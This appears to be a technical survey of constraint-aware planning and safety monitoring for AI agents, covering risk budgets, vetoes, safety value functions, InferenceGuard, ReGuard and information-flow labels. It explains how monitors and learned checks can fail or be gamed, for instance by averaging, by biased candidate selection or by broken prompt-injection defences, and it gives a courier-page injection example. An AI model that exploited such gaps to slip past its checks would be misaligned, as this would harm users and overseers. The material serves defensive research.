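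*Tail-Risk-Safe Monte Carlo Tree Search under PAC-Level Guarantees* (Zhang, Ghosh and Lan, 2025) builds a CVaR limit into a tree search. Each state has its own penalty weight λ and remaining budget. The planner adds a margin to the estimated risk of rarely tried actions, so that an action doesn't look safe just because nothing has gone wrong yet.

The difficulty is that rare events take many samples to measure. Zhang and colleagues prove that if the measured CVaR is within the limit, the true CVaR is at most ε above it, with probability at least 1 − q, once the planner has visited each internal state of the tree at least

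N = 4 ln(2K/q) / ((1 − α)² ε²)

times. K is the number of costs and 1 − α is the fraction of worst cases. For one cost, the worst 10% of cases, ε = 0.1 and q = 0.05, this comes to about 148,000 visits per state. Koh and colleagues' planner looked at no more than 20 states in an entire search.

### Vetoes, and budgets that end in one

A veto removes a plan before the planner compares task scores. If the rule depends on a fact that can be checked directly, such as whether the recipient is on an approved list, the planner doesn't need a probability. If it depends on an estimated risk, the operator must choose a cut-off, since few estimates are exactly zero. For a single choice, vetoing any plan with more than 5% risk is the same as setting a 5% limit on the probability of a violation. The estimate can also be wrong, and *Safety Hacking in Constrained Best-of-N Inference-time Scaling* (2026)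 studies outputs that pass a learned safety check but break the real rule.

Ji, Ramesh and colleagues (2025), in *On Almost Surely Safe Alignment of Large Language Models at Inference-Time*, combine a budget with a veto. Their system, InferenceGuard, steers a language model's answer while the model is writing it. It keeps track of the remaining safety budget z:

z_{t+1} = (z_t − c_t)/γ, with z_0 = d

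c_t is the safety cost of the latest addition to the text, and dividing by γ keeps the budget on the same scale as the discounted costs. The answer keeps its ordinary task score while the remaining budget z is positive, but its cost becomes infinite once z reaches zero. Safety costs can't be negative, so adding harmless text later can't restore the budget.

This tracker applies to each answer, whereas the Lagrange multiplier applies to an average over many. Ji and colleagues chose it partly because λ is hard to tune when the aim is to avoid all violations. They prove that the ideal solution is safe with a probability approaching one. In practice, they replaced the infinite penalty with a large number, and the system could compare only a limited set of continuations. It produced safe answers 91.04% of the time with Alpaca-7B and 100% of the time with Beaver-7B-v3.

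A budget tracker also works better for text than for actions in the world. *Beyond Hard Constraints* (2026) explains that tracking an exact budget can guarantee safety when results are certain, but not when they vary. Adding a word to an answer always produces the same longer answer, but the result of clicking "share" on a folder may depend on who belongs to a group that the assistant can't see. The planner would deduct the actual amount from its budget only after the click.

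### How averaging can hide a violation

All four methods require the planner to keep information about any violation until it makes its choice. The 2024 value function can lose that information because it averages 20 verdicts.

Suppose the operator tells the model to score a state 0 if it breaks a rule. One draft has the customer file attached, but the file name is small in the screenshot and the model notices it in only two of its 20 verdicts. Those two score 0 and the other 18 score 1, so the draft gets 0.90. Another draft has no attachment. The model rates it a success in 14 verdicts and on the right track in six, so it gets (14 + 3)/20 = 0.85, and the planner ranks it below the draft with the breach.

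The file is attached, so sending the email would certainly break the rule. The two zeros mean that the model detected the violation in 10% of its verdicts, not that the chance of a leak is 10%. Collecting safety verdicts separately from task verdicts would at least preserve this information. The planner could then reject any state that one verdict flags, but this would create many false alarms. If each of 20 verdicts had an independent 2% chance of wrongly flagging a clean state, about a third of clean states would be rejected.

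Some planners average a second time, as they pass values up the search tree. *Monte Carlo tree search* runs many trial continuations and commonly gives each state the average value of its actions, weighted by how often the planner has tried them:

V(s) = Σ_a (T_a/T) × c_a

T_a is the number of visits to action a, T is the total for the state and c_a is the action's estimated value or risk. Suppose the planner has visited a draft 100 times, with 90 visits going to harmless edits and 10 to attaching a file and sending it, which has a 50% risk. The draft's average risk is 5%, so it passes a 5% limit. But if attaching and sending the file has the highest task score, the planner may choose that action on reaching the draft, and the risk is then 50%. One level further up, where the draft accounts for a fifth of the visits and everything else is harmless, the average risk is only 1%. Averaging can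 also overstate risk by including a bad action that the planner would never choose.

*Beyond Expected Values* (Trinh, Nguyen and colleagues, 2026) illustrates a related problem with two actions. One always returns 5, while the other returns 10 or 0 with equal probability. A planner that stores only the mean rates them equally. The paper's planners store the distribution of results for each action and compare actions by conditional value at risk (CVaR), which favours the steady 5. In simulated planning problems, this improved the worst results and reduced catastrophic ones when the safest choice differed from the one with the best average.

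Even these planners average the CVaR scores across actions when they pass a value up the tree. Trinh and colleagues prove a bound on the expected error at the top of the tree that shrinks in proportion to 1/√n after n trial runs, so halving the bound takes four times as many runs. With only a few runs, averaging can still dilute a failure. Cao and Bansal's safety value for robots avoids this by taking the minimum along the path, so later success can't offset a failure.

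### Constraints-of-Thought: rules first, scores second

Rules can also determine which actions are admissible, and scores can then rank only those actions. The planner in *Constraints-of-Thought* (Alrashedy, Srihari and colleagues, 2025) works this way.

1. A language model turns the user's written strategy into pairs, each with an intent ("reinforce a border") and a constraint that software can test ("place 5 troops on Territory A").
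2. During a Monte Carlo tree search, the model suggests candidate actions.
3. A test κ returns 1 for each action that satisfies the current constraint and 0 for each that doesn't. The planner adds only the first group to the tree.
4. A task-specific score ranks these actions.
5. After the search, a final check deletes any unsupported actions from the finished plan.

In the office example, a rule against sending customer-file extracts to outsiders would remove plan A, and the planner would then choose B over C by task score. This requires no λ, and A stays excluded however high its task score is.

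Alrashedy and colleagues first tested the planner on *Risk*, a board game about conquering territory. The planner had to place troops to match 1,053 strategies written by people. Its score was the distance between its placements and the correct ones, so lower is better. With GPT-4.1, plain tree search scored 0.76 and tree search with constraints scored 0.51. The constrained search also had the lowest distance with all five other language models.

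The comparison with plain tree search makes the gain look larger than it is, because plain search performed poorly. GPT-4.1 scored 0.60 with a direct prompt and 0.54 when it reasoned step by step, both without any search. On the other tests, the differences were mostly small:

| Test (GPT-4.1) | Step-by-step reasoning, no search | Plain tree search | Tree search with constraints |
|---|---|---|---|
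| Design code that compiles (CADPrompt) | 92.0% | 94.5% | 95.5% |
| School maths problems (GSM8K) | 95.1% | 95.0% | 96.2% |
| Harder maths problems (Math-500) | 79.2% | 82.2% | 83.1% |
| Graduate science questions (GPQA) | 65.9% | 65.1% | 70.2% |

Another experiment is more relevant to choosing between a veto during search and a check at the end. On 100 *Risk* examples, applying the constraints during the search gave a distance of 0.75 and took 9.8 seconds per example. Filtering the candidates afterwards gave 0.86 and took 13.6 seconds. With late filtering, a plan had often broken a constraint early on, so the rest of the search was wasted.

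The constraints' own contribution is less clear. In a test on 200 examples, removing the constraints raised the distance only from 0.51 to 0.52, removing the intents raised it to 0.53, and removing both raised it to 0.79. Alrashedy and colleagues attribute the main gains to restricting the action space, but in this test either the constraints or the intents alone seemed to provide most of the benefit.

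The constraints are also often wrong. Compared with the correct placements, their precision was 0.82 and their recall 0.81, so they missed about a fifth of what they should have covered. In the board game, performance fell only gradually when the researchers corrupted up to 30% of the constraints, but a privacy rule that is missing from the list gives no protection. The opposite error also occurred when one player described the yellow continent as a good starting point from which to reach the others, and the planner put all 14 troops on a single yellow territory. The player's own placement covered five territories on several continents.

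The veto isn't absolute either. If no candidate satisfies the current constraint, the algorithm switches to a second, apparently looser test so that the search can continue. The *Risk* version also scores each placement with

V = Σ w_i g_i − λ Σ c_m

where the g_i measure six goals, the w_i are their weights and each of the nine c_m is 1 if the placement breaks a particular constraint. Alrashedy and colleagues set λ high enough for one violation to outweigh all the goals together. This ranks every compliant placement above every violating one, but if they all violate something, one of them still comes first. For a board game, a flawed move may be better than none. For an email containing customer data, the operator would probably want the assistant to stop.

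### One risk budget for a tree of agents

A limit on each plan doesn't limit the total risk when many plans run. The problem grows when agents create other agents, each of which may ask to send data or deploy code. *Spawn Freely, Act Sparingly* (Wang, 2026) proposes a shared budget for the whole tree of agents.

Agents can explore freely in a sandbox, where outside controls prevent the harm in question. The risk budget δ belongs to the tree as a whole, and new agents can't copy it. When an agent wants to do something irreversible, a program called the governor handles the request:

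1. It applies fixed rules, such as which recipients are allowed.
2. It obtains a certificate a_i, an upper bound on the probability that this action will cause the harm.
3. If a_i is more than the available budget, it refuses or asks for a narrower request.
4. Otherwise it deducts a_i and authorises the action once.

A refused request doesn't use up any of the budget. A retry needs a new certificate, and human approval doesn't bypass the process. With a budget of 0.05, the office assistant could carry out plan B twice at 0.02 each time. That would leave 0.01, so the governor would refuse a third attempt.

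Wang's main theorem guarantees the total. Let H_i be the event that the i-th authorised action causes harm, and F_{i−1} everything the governor could have observed before approving it. If

P(H_i | F_{i−1}) ≤ a_i for every action, and Σ a_i ≤ δ,

then the probability that any action in the tree causes harm is at most δ. The proof uses the fact that the chance of at least one event is never more than the sum of their separate chances. This holds even if the events are related, so the agents may share the same faults, and the tree can grow in any direction.

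The certificate is the hard part, because it has to hold given everything that led the agent to choose this action. An average error rate isn't enough. Wang gives a counterexample in which half the candidates are harmless and half have a risk of 2r. A monitor that reports r for all of them is right on average, but if the parent agent can recognise the risky half and requests only those, the true risk is double the reported one. An office assistant could do the same without bad intent if the riskier drafts, those with attachments, are also the ones that best complete the task. The theorem assumes valid certificates, and Wang states that a learned monitor's score doesn't qualify by itself.

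Wang also examines when to deduct the risk. If the governor deducted 0.01 for every candidate an agent created, a budget of 0.05 would allow only five. If it deducts risk only for the candidate that acts, the agent can compare more of them. In a simulation, this raised the best number of candidates to 14 and the average net benefit from 0.697 to 0.737. The simulation used random numbers rather than real agents, and its risk deductions were correct by design. It also assumed that comparing candidates is harmless, which isn't true when Koh and colleagues' planner runs on a live website.

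A second model shows how risk can accumulate without a shared budget. Suppose each agent passes its permission to act to an average of R new agents, and each agent independently causes harm with probability 0.005. The chance of harm somewhere in the resulting tree of agents is 1.23% for R = 0.6, 9.68% for R = 1 and 51.86% for R = 1.4. When R is above 1, the tree may keep growing forever, and making each agent safer hardly helps. For R = 1.4, cutting the risk per agent to 0.00001 still leaves a 51.10% chance of harm. Real systems have limited depth and computing power, so these figures illustrate a tendency and don't predict an accident rate.

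A penalty can also be derived from the budget. For a simplified tree, Wang derives a weight λ for risk, and each agent can subtract λ times an action's charge from the action's expected benefit. The agents then share the budget efficiently without a central planner comparing all their options. However, this penalty limits only the average total charge across many runs, so a system that used it would still need the governor, whose deductions limit the total in every run.

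The guarantee also depends on what counts as harm. Under a rule against sending customer data outside the company, the assistant can open the customer file inside the sandbox without using any of the budget. But if the rule forbids the assistant from reading the file at all, opening it is already an irreversible action and needs its own certificate.

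## Learning to predict whether a plan will end in a violation

Penalties, budgets and vetoes all need an estimate of whether a plan will break a rule. Checking the current state isn't always enough, because a violation can become unavoidable before it happens.

In *From Refusal to Recovery*, Pandya, Bland and colleagues (2025) gave an agent, Meta's Llama-3.1-8B model, a shopping cart with seven items worth $469.89. The agent had to bring the total below $50 before checkout and could remove at most five items. It first removed items priced at $68.50, $23.95 and $14.47. That left items at $209.99, $101.99, $34.00 and $16.99, with two removals to go. Removing the two most expensive would have left $50.99, so the agent could no longer meet the budget, even though it had not bought anything yet. It finished with a total of $118.98.

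The office assistant can get into the same position. Suppose the company's mail server holds every message in an outbox for a minute and offers no way to cancel it. The assistant clicks "send" on the draft with the customer file attached. For the next minute, a check for leaked data finds nothing wrong because the file is still inside the company, but the assistant can no longer stop it from reaching the supplier.

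### Two definitions of a safety value

One way to look ahead is to estimate the probability that the finished sequence will be safe, given everything that has happened so far. Einbinder, Davidov and colleagues (2026), in *Selective Safety Steering via Value-Filtered Decoding*, write this for a language model's answer as

V(X, Y_{1:t}) = P_π( r(X, Y) = 1 | X, Y_{1:t} )

X is the user's prompt, Y_{1:t} is the text up to step t, and r is 1 if the complete answer Y is safe and 0 if it isn't. The subscript π means that the original model writes the rest as usual. This *probability value* therefore depends on which model proposes the text.

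The other definition comes from control theory, where engineers use it to keep vehicles and robots out of danger. It is the recursion behind Cao and Bansal's robot filter:

V(s) = min( l(s), max_a V(s′) )

Here s′ is the state that action a leads to, and l is negative in a violating state. Often l is a distance, such as the gap between a car and the nearest obstacle. As in the robot filter, this *reachability value* is negative once a violation has happened or can no longer be avoided.

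To apply the recursion to the outbox example, let l be +1 while the customer file is inside the company and −1 once it has left. The calculation runs backwards from the end:

1. *Email delivered.* The file has left and nothing can bring it back, so V = −1.
2. *Email in the outbox.* The assistant can wait, open another page or close the browser. All three lead to delivery, so V = min(+1, max(−1, −1, −1)) = −1.
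3. *File attached to the draft.* Clicking "send" leads to the outbox, worth −1. Removing the file leads to a clean draft, worth +1. So V = min(+1, max(−1, +1)) = +1.
4. *Clean draft.* The assistant can send the email without the file, so V = +1.

The current-state check l and the reachability value V differ only for the outbox, where l fails. A planner can also use V to judge an action before executing it. While the draft is still open, "send" would lead to a state where V is −1, so the planner can block the click.

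The probability value also depends on how the proposer behaves. Suppose it attaches the file to half of its clean drafts and sends the other half as they are. Once the file is attached, it clicks "send" nine times out of ten. Otherwise, it removes the file for good and then sends the email.

| State | Current check l | Reachability value | Probability value |
|---|---|---|---|
| Clean draft | +1 | +1 | 0.55 |
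| File attached | +1 | +1 | 0.10 |
| Email in the outbox | +1 | −1 | 0 |
| Email delivered | −1 | −1 | 0 |

The two definitions differ most on the draft with the file attached. The reachability value is +1 because a safe action is still available, but the probability value is only 0.10 because this proposer rarely chooses it. A planner that vetoed every state with a probability value below 0.5 would stop the assistant from attaching the file. A planner using the reachability value would allow the attachment and block only the click on "send". It would interfere less but depend on something choosing the safe action in time.

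The recursion as written also assumes that each action has one known result. When results vary, Pandya and colleagues average V over the possible next states. This can hide a risk, just as averaging verdicts can. An action that leads to a value of +1 nine times out of ten and −1 otherwise averages 0.8, which looks safe. They note that a stricter version would guard against every state consistent with what the agent has observed.

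### Value-filtered decoding

At each step, a language model assigns a probability to every possible next token. *Decoding* is picking one. Value-filtered decoding, a method from Einbinder and colleagues, rejects any token that would make the probability value too low.

They learn the value from the model's own answers:

1. The model answers 5,000 prompts, 16 or 24 times each depending on the dataset.
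2. A second language model, Llama-3.1-8B, labels each finished answer as safe or unsafe.
3. A small network, called a probe, learns to predict the label from the first model's internal state at each token. Every token in an answer carries the label of the whole answer, so the probe has to recognise early signs of a bad ending.

At inference time, the model draws a token and the probe estimates the value of the text with that token added. If the estimate is at least c, the model keeps the token. Otherwise it draws up to 39 more and keeps the first one that passes. If none passes, it takes the one with the highest estimated value.

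The filtered distribution is

π_c(y) = π(y) / Z if V ≥ c, and 0 otherwise

where Z is the total probability of the permitted tokens. This is a veto applied to single tokens. Several earlier methods apply something closer to a penalty and multiply each token's probability by exp(λV). Suppose two tokens are equally likely and have values of 0.9 and 0.1. With λ = 2, the model still picks the risky one about 17% of the time, whereas a filter at c = 0.5 never picks it. If the values were 0.9 and 0.7, the filter would leave the odds at 50–50, while the multiplication would shift them to about 60–40 although neither token is a problem.

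The researchers prove that if V is exact and at least one token always passes, filtering can't lower the probability of a safe answer. This is because the value of a text is the average of the values it could have after the next token, and removing the lowest of these can't reduce the average.

They also prove a limit on false alarms. Among answers that would have been safe anyway, the share in which V ever falls below c is at most

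( c / (1 − c) ) × E[ (1 − p) / p ]

where p is the model's probability of answering a given prompt safely, and the average is over prompts with safe answers. For prompts with p = 0.9, the limit is 11% at c = 0.5 and 44% at c = 0.8. For prompts with p = 0.5, it is already 100% at c = 0.5 and guarantees nothing.

Both proofs require the true probability, but the probe only estimates it. The researchers therefore use held-out safe answers to choose c so that the filter would have changed at most a share α of them. This restores the limit on false alarms for any probe, as long as new safe answers resemble the held-out ones. It does not limit misses, because if a probe assigned every text the same value, the filter could meet the guarantee by never intervening.

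A third result is that an error in the estimate affects the filter only if it moves a token across the threshold c, whereas under multiplication every error changes the odds. With λ = 10, errors of up to 0.1 can move up to 46% of the probability to the wrong tokens under multiplication. Errors of that size do not affect the filter if no token's value lies within 0.1 of c, but the filter loses this advantage when many values lie close to c.

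The researchers compared the filter with ordinary decoding and three other steering methods that used the same probe, on three collections of prompts that often invite harmful answers. In one test, they chose settings that made the filter comparable with controlled decoding, which uses the multiplication rule. The filter produced 93.5%, 93.5% and 92.5% safe answers on the three collections, compared with 90.5%, 79.5% and 88.5% for controlled decoding and 84%, 76% and 86% without steering. When the researchers added random noise to the values at four strengths, the filter stayed ahead in 11 of the 12 comparisons.

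These gains came with loose limits on false alarms, which allowed the filter to disturb 45%, 85% and 65% of safe answers. The results for one collection, HH-RLHF, show how much the gain depends on this limit:

| Limit on false alarms (α) | Answers left unchanged | Safe answers | Helpful answers |
|---|---|---|---|
| 5% | 83.2% | 83.0% | 50.0% |
| 25% | 63.6% | 89.5% | 47.5% |
| 45% | 44.2% | 93.5% | 45.0% |
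| 65% | 31.4% | 96.0% | 43.0% |
| 85% | 12.8% | 96.0% | 42.0% |

At the 5% limit, the filter changed about 17% of the answers but did not raise the share of safe ones. Changing a token doesn't necessarily change whether the finished answer is safe. In one published example, the original model refused to help make a petrol bomb, while the filtered version started to describe one. The fall in helpfulness is less of a concern than it looks, because the judge counted every refusal as unhelpful, even when the request was harmful.

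At a cut-off of 0.5, the probe also missed 47% of the unsafe answers in the BeaverTails collection. Its overall accuracy in the first quarter of an answer was still about 93%, because close to nine in ten answers were safe. Its estimates were off by 13 to 20 percentage points on average, so a value of 0.9 doesn't reliably mean a 90% probability. The same judge model, with the same safety instructions, labelled the training answers and scored the results, so the experiments measure how well the filter meets that judge's standard. The researchers agreed with the judge on 256 of 280 sampled answers.

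### InferenceGuard

InferenceGuard, which tracks a remaining safety budget, also has to look ahead, because the budget alone reflects only the current state. Ji and colleagues found that adding the budget to two methods that choose one token at a time was ineffective. The budget did not affect the choice of token until it ran out, and by then the answer could no longer be made safe.

They include the remaining budget, z, in the state, along with the prompt and the text so far. Two identical half-written answers can then have different values if one has less budget left. They also train a *critic*, a small network that takes the language model's internal state and z as input. It predicts the probability that some budget will remain at the end and how well the finished answer will do the task.

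To produce training data, the base model gives five answers to each training prompt in PKU-SafeRLHF, another collection of prompts about harmful topics. A learned cost model scores the answers for harm, and a reward model scores them for helpfulness. Ji and colleagues use the final result of each answer as the critic's target at every step. Training the critic on its own later predictions is more common, but it would combine safety and helpfulness in one number. Keeping them separate also lets an operator change the size of the penalty without retraining the critic.

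InferenceGuard then searches over blocks of text:

1. The language model writes several possible continuations, called beams, each a fixed number of tokens long.
2. For each unfinished beam, the critic predicts whether the budget will last. If the probability is above 0.5, the beam's score is its predicted task result. Otherwise the beam gets a large penalty.
3. For a finished answer, the system uses the actual budget and task result instead of the predictions.
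4. The best beams survive, and the process repeats. If no beam is safe, the model tries again without the tokens that the failed beams used at the same positions.

The 0.5 cut-off is lenient. A beam with a 45% chance of going over budget keeps its full score, so the search relies on later checks to catch the beams that do go over.

"Almost surely" in the paper's title refers to the proof about the ideal version, which gives an infinite penalty for using up the budget. If the best way of writing answers has a finite average penalty, its probability of breaking the limit is zero, because even a tiny chance of an infinite penalty would make the average infinite. The argument is sound, but it depends mainly on there being a way of writing with a finite average penalty. Ji and colleagues assume that one exists and that the system finds the best one, which a search guided by a learned critic may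 not do.

InferenceGuard's safety rate is the share of test answers whose total cost stayed within a budget of 10. Beaver-7B-v3 scored 100%, but it had already been through safety training. Alpaca-7B had not, and about one in eleven of its answers exceeded the budget. The cost model is a learned estimate of harm, so an answer can count as safe because the model underestimates its harm.

The comparison included four other methods, each with a penalty λ for safety costs. Ji and colleagues report that none of the penalised versions satisfied the constraint, and that the penalty made them too cautious on answers that were already safe. One, ARGS, avoided harm mainly by writing very short answers. The closest competitors were versions of best-of-N (writing several full answers and picking one) and beam search with the budget tracker but no critic. This suggests that the tracker accounts for much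 of the improvement and that the critic adds to it by predicting violations before the answer is finished.

### ReGuard

Pandya and colleagues' system, ReGuard, learns the reachability value for agents. It combines a monitor, which estimates whether an action leaves the agent a safe way to continue, with a recovery policy, which takes over when the monitor estimates that it doesn't. Both come from one fine-tuned language model with about a billion parameters, which reads a text description of the situation and assigns each action a value, Q. The recovery policy chooses the actions with the highest Q.

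The training data come from trial and error in a simulator instead of a judge's labels. After each action the simulator returns the margin l, such as the distance to the nearest obstacle, and the training algorithm moves Q towards

(1 − γ) l(s′) + γ min{ l(s′), max_a′ Q(s′, a′) }

This is the recursion from before with a discount γ, which ensures that the repeated updates converge. As with discounted costs, delayed harm counts for less. If an action makes a leak certain but k harmless-looking steps come before the leak, and l is +1 or −1 as in the outbox example, the formula gives Q = 1 − 2γ^k. With γ = 0.9, an action with one such step scores −0.8 and the monitor rejects it. With seven steps, it scores +0.04 and the monitor allows it.

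Training a language model this way needs two adjustments, which Pandya and colleagues describe in an early version of the paper. First, the model writes an action as several tokens, but the world changes only when the action is complete, so only the last token receives the new margin and the others receive the old one. Second, the model may choose only tokens to which the original model assigns a high probability, because searching its whole vocabulary would probably produce gibberish.

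In use, the agent's action goes ahead if Q is above zero. Otherwise ReGuard substitutes an action of its own.

The main test was a simulated car that drove past obstacles at constant speed. At each step the model read its position and the distances to obstacles, then chose to steer left, steer right or go straight. In this comparison, each system chose every action itself:

| System in control | Reached the goal safely | Crashed or left the road |
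|---|---|---|
| Controller with access to exact positions | 85.2% | 13.2% |
| ReGuard | 77.3% | 18.8% |
| Model trained on an AI judge's ratings of single actions | 44.4% | 55.6% |
| GPT-5 with minimal reasoning | 39.5% | 59.4% |
| GPT-4o | 31.7% | 68.2% |

The low scores of GPT-5 and GPT-4o are little evidence of what current models could do with time to reason. The comparison with the judge-trained model is more informative. When the researchers replaced the judge's ratings with labels from the controller that knew the exact positions, the same kind of training reached 81.9%, so the weakness was in the judge's predictions of what would happen next.

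A second experiment tested whether predicting a crash one step ahead is enough to avoid it. The researchers trained a version of LlamaGuard, a widely used safety classifier, to predict whether the next action would cause a crash. Pairing it with the recovery policy that had scored 81.9% on its own hardly improved the agents' success rate, because by the time a crash was one step away, even a good recovery policy could no longer avoid it. ReGuard had the highest success rate with all three agents in the test. LlamaGuard by itself had the fewest crashes, but only because it stopped the simulation when it predicted one, and a real moving car can't stop instantly.

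ReGuard's monitor also overestimated how well its recovery policy could prevent crashes. The monitor agreed closely with the one in the controller that was given exact positions, and it rejected only 1% of the actions from which an ideal driver could have recovered. But of the actions that led to a crash despite ReGuard's attempt to recover, it had rejected only 56%. The reachability value assumes the best possible action at every later step, and the recovery policy didn't always choose that action.

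In the shopping test, ReGuard brought the cart under $50 from seven of eight starting carts. GPT-4o also succeeded from seven without special training, and the unaided Llama models succeeded from four or five. These differences are weak evidence because the test used only eight carts. In a third test, the guardrail could only give written advice to a simulated driver. It received the correct steering action and had to word the advice persuasively. The driver's success rate rose from 44.9% to 64.2%, and from 26.4% to 41.6% when the driver followed only advice that sounded urgent.

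If the agent's internal description of the world is accurate, the exact reachability value provably identifies the states from which the agent can stay safe. Pandya and colleagues don't prove this for the learned version, so the evidence for it comes from the simulations.

### Why results on text may not carry over to actions

Value-filtered decoding and InferenceGuard have been tested only on written answers. ReGuard has been tested on actions, but only in simulation and without private data. For several reasons, the two text methods are likely to lose some accuracy when applied to an agent's actions.

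A system checking a half-written answer can see all of the text so far, and everything else that will determine whether the finished text is safe is inside the model writing it. An action's result, however, can depend on hidden facts, as with the shared folder, and training can't make a probe read information the model doesn't have. ReGuard worked from text descriptions, but these included the distance to every obstacle or the price of every item.

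Discarding a token also has no effect on the world, so value-filtered decoding can try 40 tokens and keep one, and InferenceGuard can abandon a whole beam. A planner can discard actions in the same way only if it checks them before executing them.

Training examples are also much harder to collect. Einbinder and colleagues could generate 120,000 answers for one collection, and about 14% of the answers they sampled for calibration were unsafe. At that rate, the training set would contain nearly 17,000 unsafe examples. If an office assistant leaked data in one task out of 1,000, 120,000 runs would produce only 120 leaks. Each run would involve many page loads, and the leaks would have to happen in a simulated company. Test environments such as WebArena-Pro, which has an email client and file store, could provide the setting, but someone would still have to write software to detect leaks.

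Finally, a judge can label a finished answer by reading it, but an action's consequences may appear later and somewhere else, for instance when an outsider opens a shared link the following week. A run that showed no violation when it ended would then be mislabeled as safe.

With a learned safety value, an operator also can't change a rule just by rewording it. ReGuard learns its value for one fixed rule, so a new rule would require more training, although the agent would stay the same.

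### When the proposer changes

A probability value is specific to one proposer. Suppose the company replaces the office assistant's language model with one that removes the file from nine out of ten drafts before sending them. The true value of the draft with the file attached rises from 0.10 to 0.90, and a planner that kept the old value would block a state that is now usually harmless. If the new model instead removed the file less often than the original, the old value would be too high and the planner would miss violations. With value-filtered decoding, the operator would need a new probe for any replacement model, because the probe reads the internal state of one particular model.

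The planner can cause the same mismatch even if the model stays the same. A draft's value predicts the outcome if the proposer continues as usual, but a planner samples many suggestions and acts on the ones it prefers. Suppose the proposer removes the file from 95% of drafts, so that a draft with the file attached has a value of 0.95 and passes a threshold of 0.9. Koh and colleagues' planner samples the proposer 20 times in each state, so the chance that at least one suggestion is to send the email with the file is 1 − 0.95^20, or about 64%. If there are only a few different suggestions, the planner executes all of them, and the supplier gets the file in nearly two-thirds of cases instead of the predicted 5%.

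Value-filtered decoding also changes the proposer's behaviour, but in a safer direction, because it removes low-value tokens without changing the relative odds of the others. If the value is exact, the filtered model is at least as safe as the original model's value predicts. A search that favours high task scores doesn't guarantee this, since it can make risky actions more common if they help with the task.

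The reachability value is based on the best available action, so it doesn't depend on which actions the proposer tends to choose. Pandya and colleagues trained ReGuard once and used it to protect Llama models with about one, three and eight billion parameters, and it improved the success rate of all three. This is encouraging, but the models belong to one family and controlled the same simulated car. A very different agent might reach situations that never came up in training.

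This independence also requires a recovery policy that can act. With ReGuard's monitor alone, the draft with the file attached would still have a value of +1, even if the proposer never suggested removing the file.

An operator could retrain a probability value on runs of the complete planner, so that it reflects what the planner does and not just what the proposer suggests. The new value would change which plans the planner selects, so the operator would have to measure the violation rate again after each round of retraining.

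## Stating privacy and security rules so that a planner can check them

Any method of learning a safety value needs a test of whether a state or action breaks the rule. For ReGuard's simulated car, the test was a distance, and a car's distance from a wall doesn't depend on who is driving or why. There is no similar measurement for whether an email breaks a privacy or security rule.

The same text sent to the same recipient can be harmless in one case and a privacy breach in another. Suppose the assistant writes "14 Mill Lane" in its message to the supplier. If this is the supplier's own depot, nobody loses any privacy. If it is a customer's home, sending it is acceptable when the supplier needs it to deliver that customer's order, but a breach when the supplier wants it for advertising.

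Helen Nissenbaum, a philosopher who studies information technology, based her theory of privacy, *contextual integrity*, on differences like these. It describes a flow of information by the person the information is about, the sender, the recipient, the type of information and the terms on which it is shared. A flow is appropriate if it follows the norms of the setting the information came from. On this view, whether sharing an address violates privacy depends on the whole flow, so a classifier that only recognises addresses can't distinguish a privacy breach from sharing an address for a delivery.

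The facts needed to check a rule may also be missing from the screen. A screenshot of the draft shows the address and the name in the "To" field, but not that the address came from the customer file, that the supplier's inbox forwards to a subcontractor, or what the customer agreed to. Koh and colleagues' value function also receives the list of earlier actions, which might show that the assistant opened the customer file, but not which words it copied.

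Security rules have a similar gap. Forwarding an invoice to a new address is ordinary work if the user asked for it, but an attack if the request came from a prompt injection. A prompt injection is text in the agent's environment that acts as instructions the user never gave. To distinguish the two cases, the check needs the source of the instruction.

### Classifiers, written rules and data labels

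An operator can get the verdict from three kinds of check:

| Check | What it examines | A rule it suits | How it tends to fail |
|---|---|---|---|
| Learned classifier | The page, the action and a policy in plain language | "Share only what the supplier needs" | It misjudges the case, or an attacker fools it |
| Written rule | The sequence of actions and their inputs | "Look up the order before emailing about it" | Nobody wrote a rule for the case |
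| Data label | Where each piece of data came from | "Customer data stays inside the company" | The label is wrong, or too broad |

*SafePred* uses a language model as the classifier. The model receives the written policies, the agent's reasoning, the proposed action and the predicted changes. It then follows a checklist to determine what each policy prohibits, what the action will do and whether the two conflict. Under its instructions, only the agent's own actions count as violations, so a malicious message on the page doesn't count unless the agent complies with it. The model can also consider the purpose of an email if its input states that purpose.

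The weakness is that its verdict is still a prediction. Kolluri, Sharma and colleagues (2026), in *Optimizing Agent Planning for Security and Autonomy*, cite a study in which attackers broke a combination of two learned defences against prompt injection every time, and 12 other defences with similar ease. They argue that an agent handling sensitive data can't rely on such defences alone, and they use data labels instead.

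### Following labels into an email

*Information-flow control*, which dates from the 1970s, attaches labels to data and carries them along as software copies, combines or summarises it. Kolluri and colleagues use an integrity label, which marks data as trusted or untrusted, and a confidentiality label, which lists who may read it.

Suppose the assistant's user is Maya and her manager is Tom. The company labels its data as follows:

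| Data | Integrity | Permitted readers |
|---|---|---|
| Customer file | Trusted | Maya, Tom |
| Order record | Trusted | Maya, Tom, the supplier |
| Supplier's email address, from the contact list | Trusted | Maya, Tom, the supplier |
| A courier's web page | Untrusted | Everyone |

The assistant wants to tell the supplier about the order and the customer's delivery instructions.

1. It asks a language model to summarise the order record and the relevant part of the customer file. Only people who may read both sources may read the result: {Maya, Tom, supplier} ∩ {Maya, Tom} = {Maya, Tom}.
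2. It pastes the summary into a draft. The draft now has the same two permitted readers.
3. It takes the supplier's address from the contact list and tries to send the email. The rule for sending, which Kolluri and colleagues call *permitted flow*, requires every recipient to be a permitted reader. The supplier isn't one, so the software blocks the email.
4. The assistant writes a second draft from the order record alone. The supplier may read this one, so the email goes out.

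The check treats a model's output as if it could contain anything from its inputs, regardless of the wording. It would therefore block the first draft even if the summary left out every customer detail. It also works when the evidence is hard to see. In the earlier example, where only two of 20 verdicts accounted for the attached file, the label would have come with the file whatever the screenshot showed.

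This caution can also block plans the company might want to allow. Of the three plans for giving the supplier a delivery address, the label blocks both attaching an extract (plan A) and copying one address (plan B), because both use data from the customer file. Only the email without an address remains. To allow plan B, the company would have to give each delivery address its own label, with the supplier as a permitted reader. Even that label wouldn't restrict purpose, so the assistant could also send the supplier the address for advertising, unless the company kept separate labels for separate uses.

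The integrity label deals with attacks. Suppose the assistant visits the courier's web page to find the delivery date, and the page contains an instruction to send all order updates to a new email address. If the assistant copies that address into the "To" field, the address keeps its untrusted label. A second rule, *trusted action*, requires both the decision to act and the important inputs, such as the recipient, to come from trusted data. The software therefore blocks the email without having to recognise the text as an attack, but it would also block a genuine change of address.

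Once the agent reads the page, the text is in the planner's context and could influence any later decision, so the software marks the whole context as untrusted. Information-flow control therefore restricts the agent whether or not it obeys the instruction, whereas *SafePred* would intervene only if the agent obeyed.

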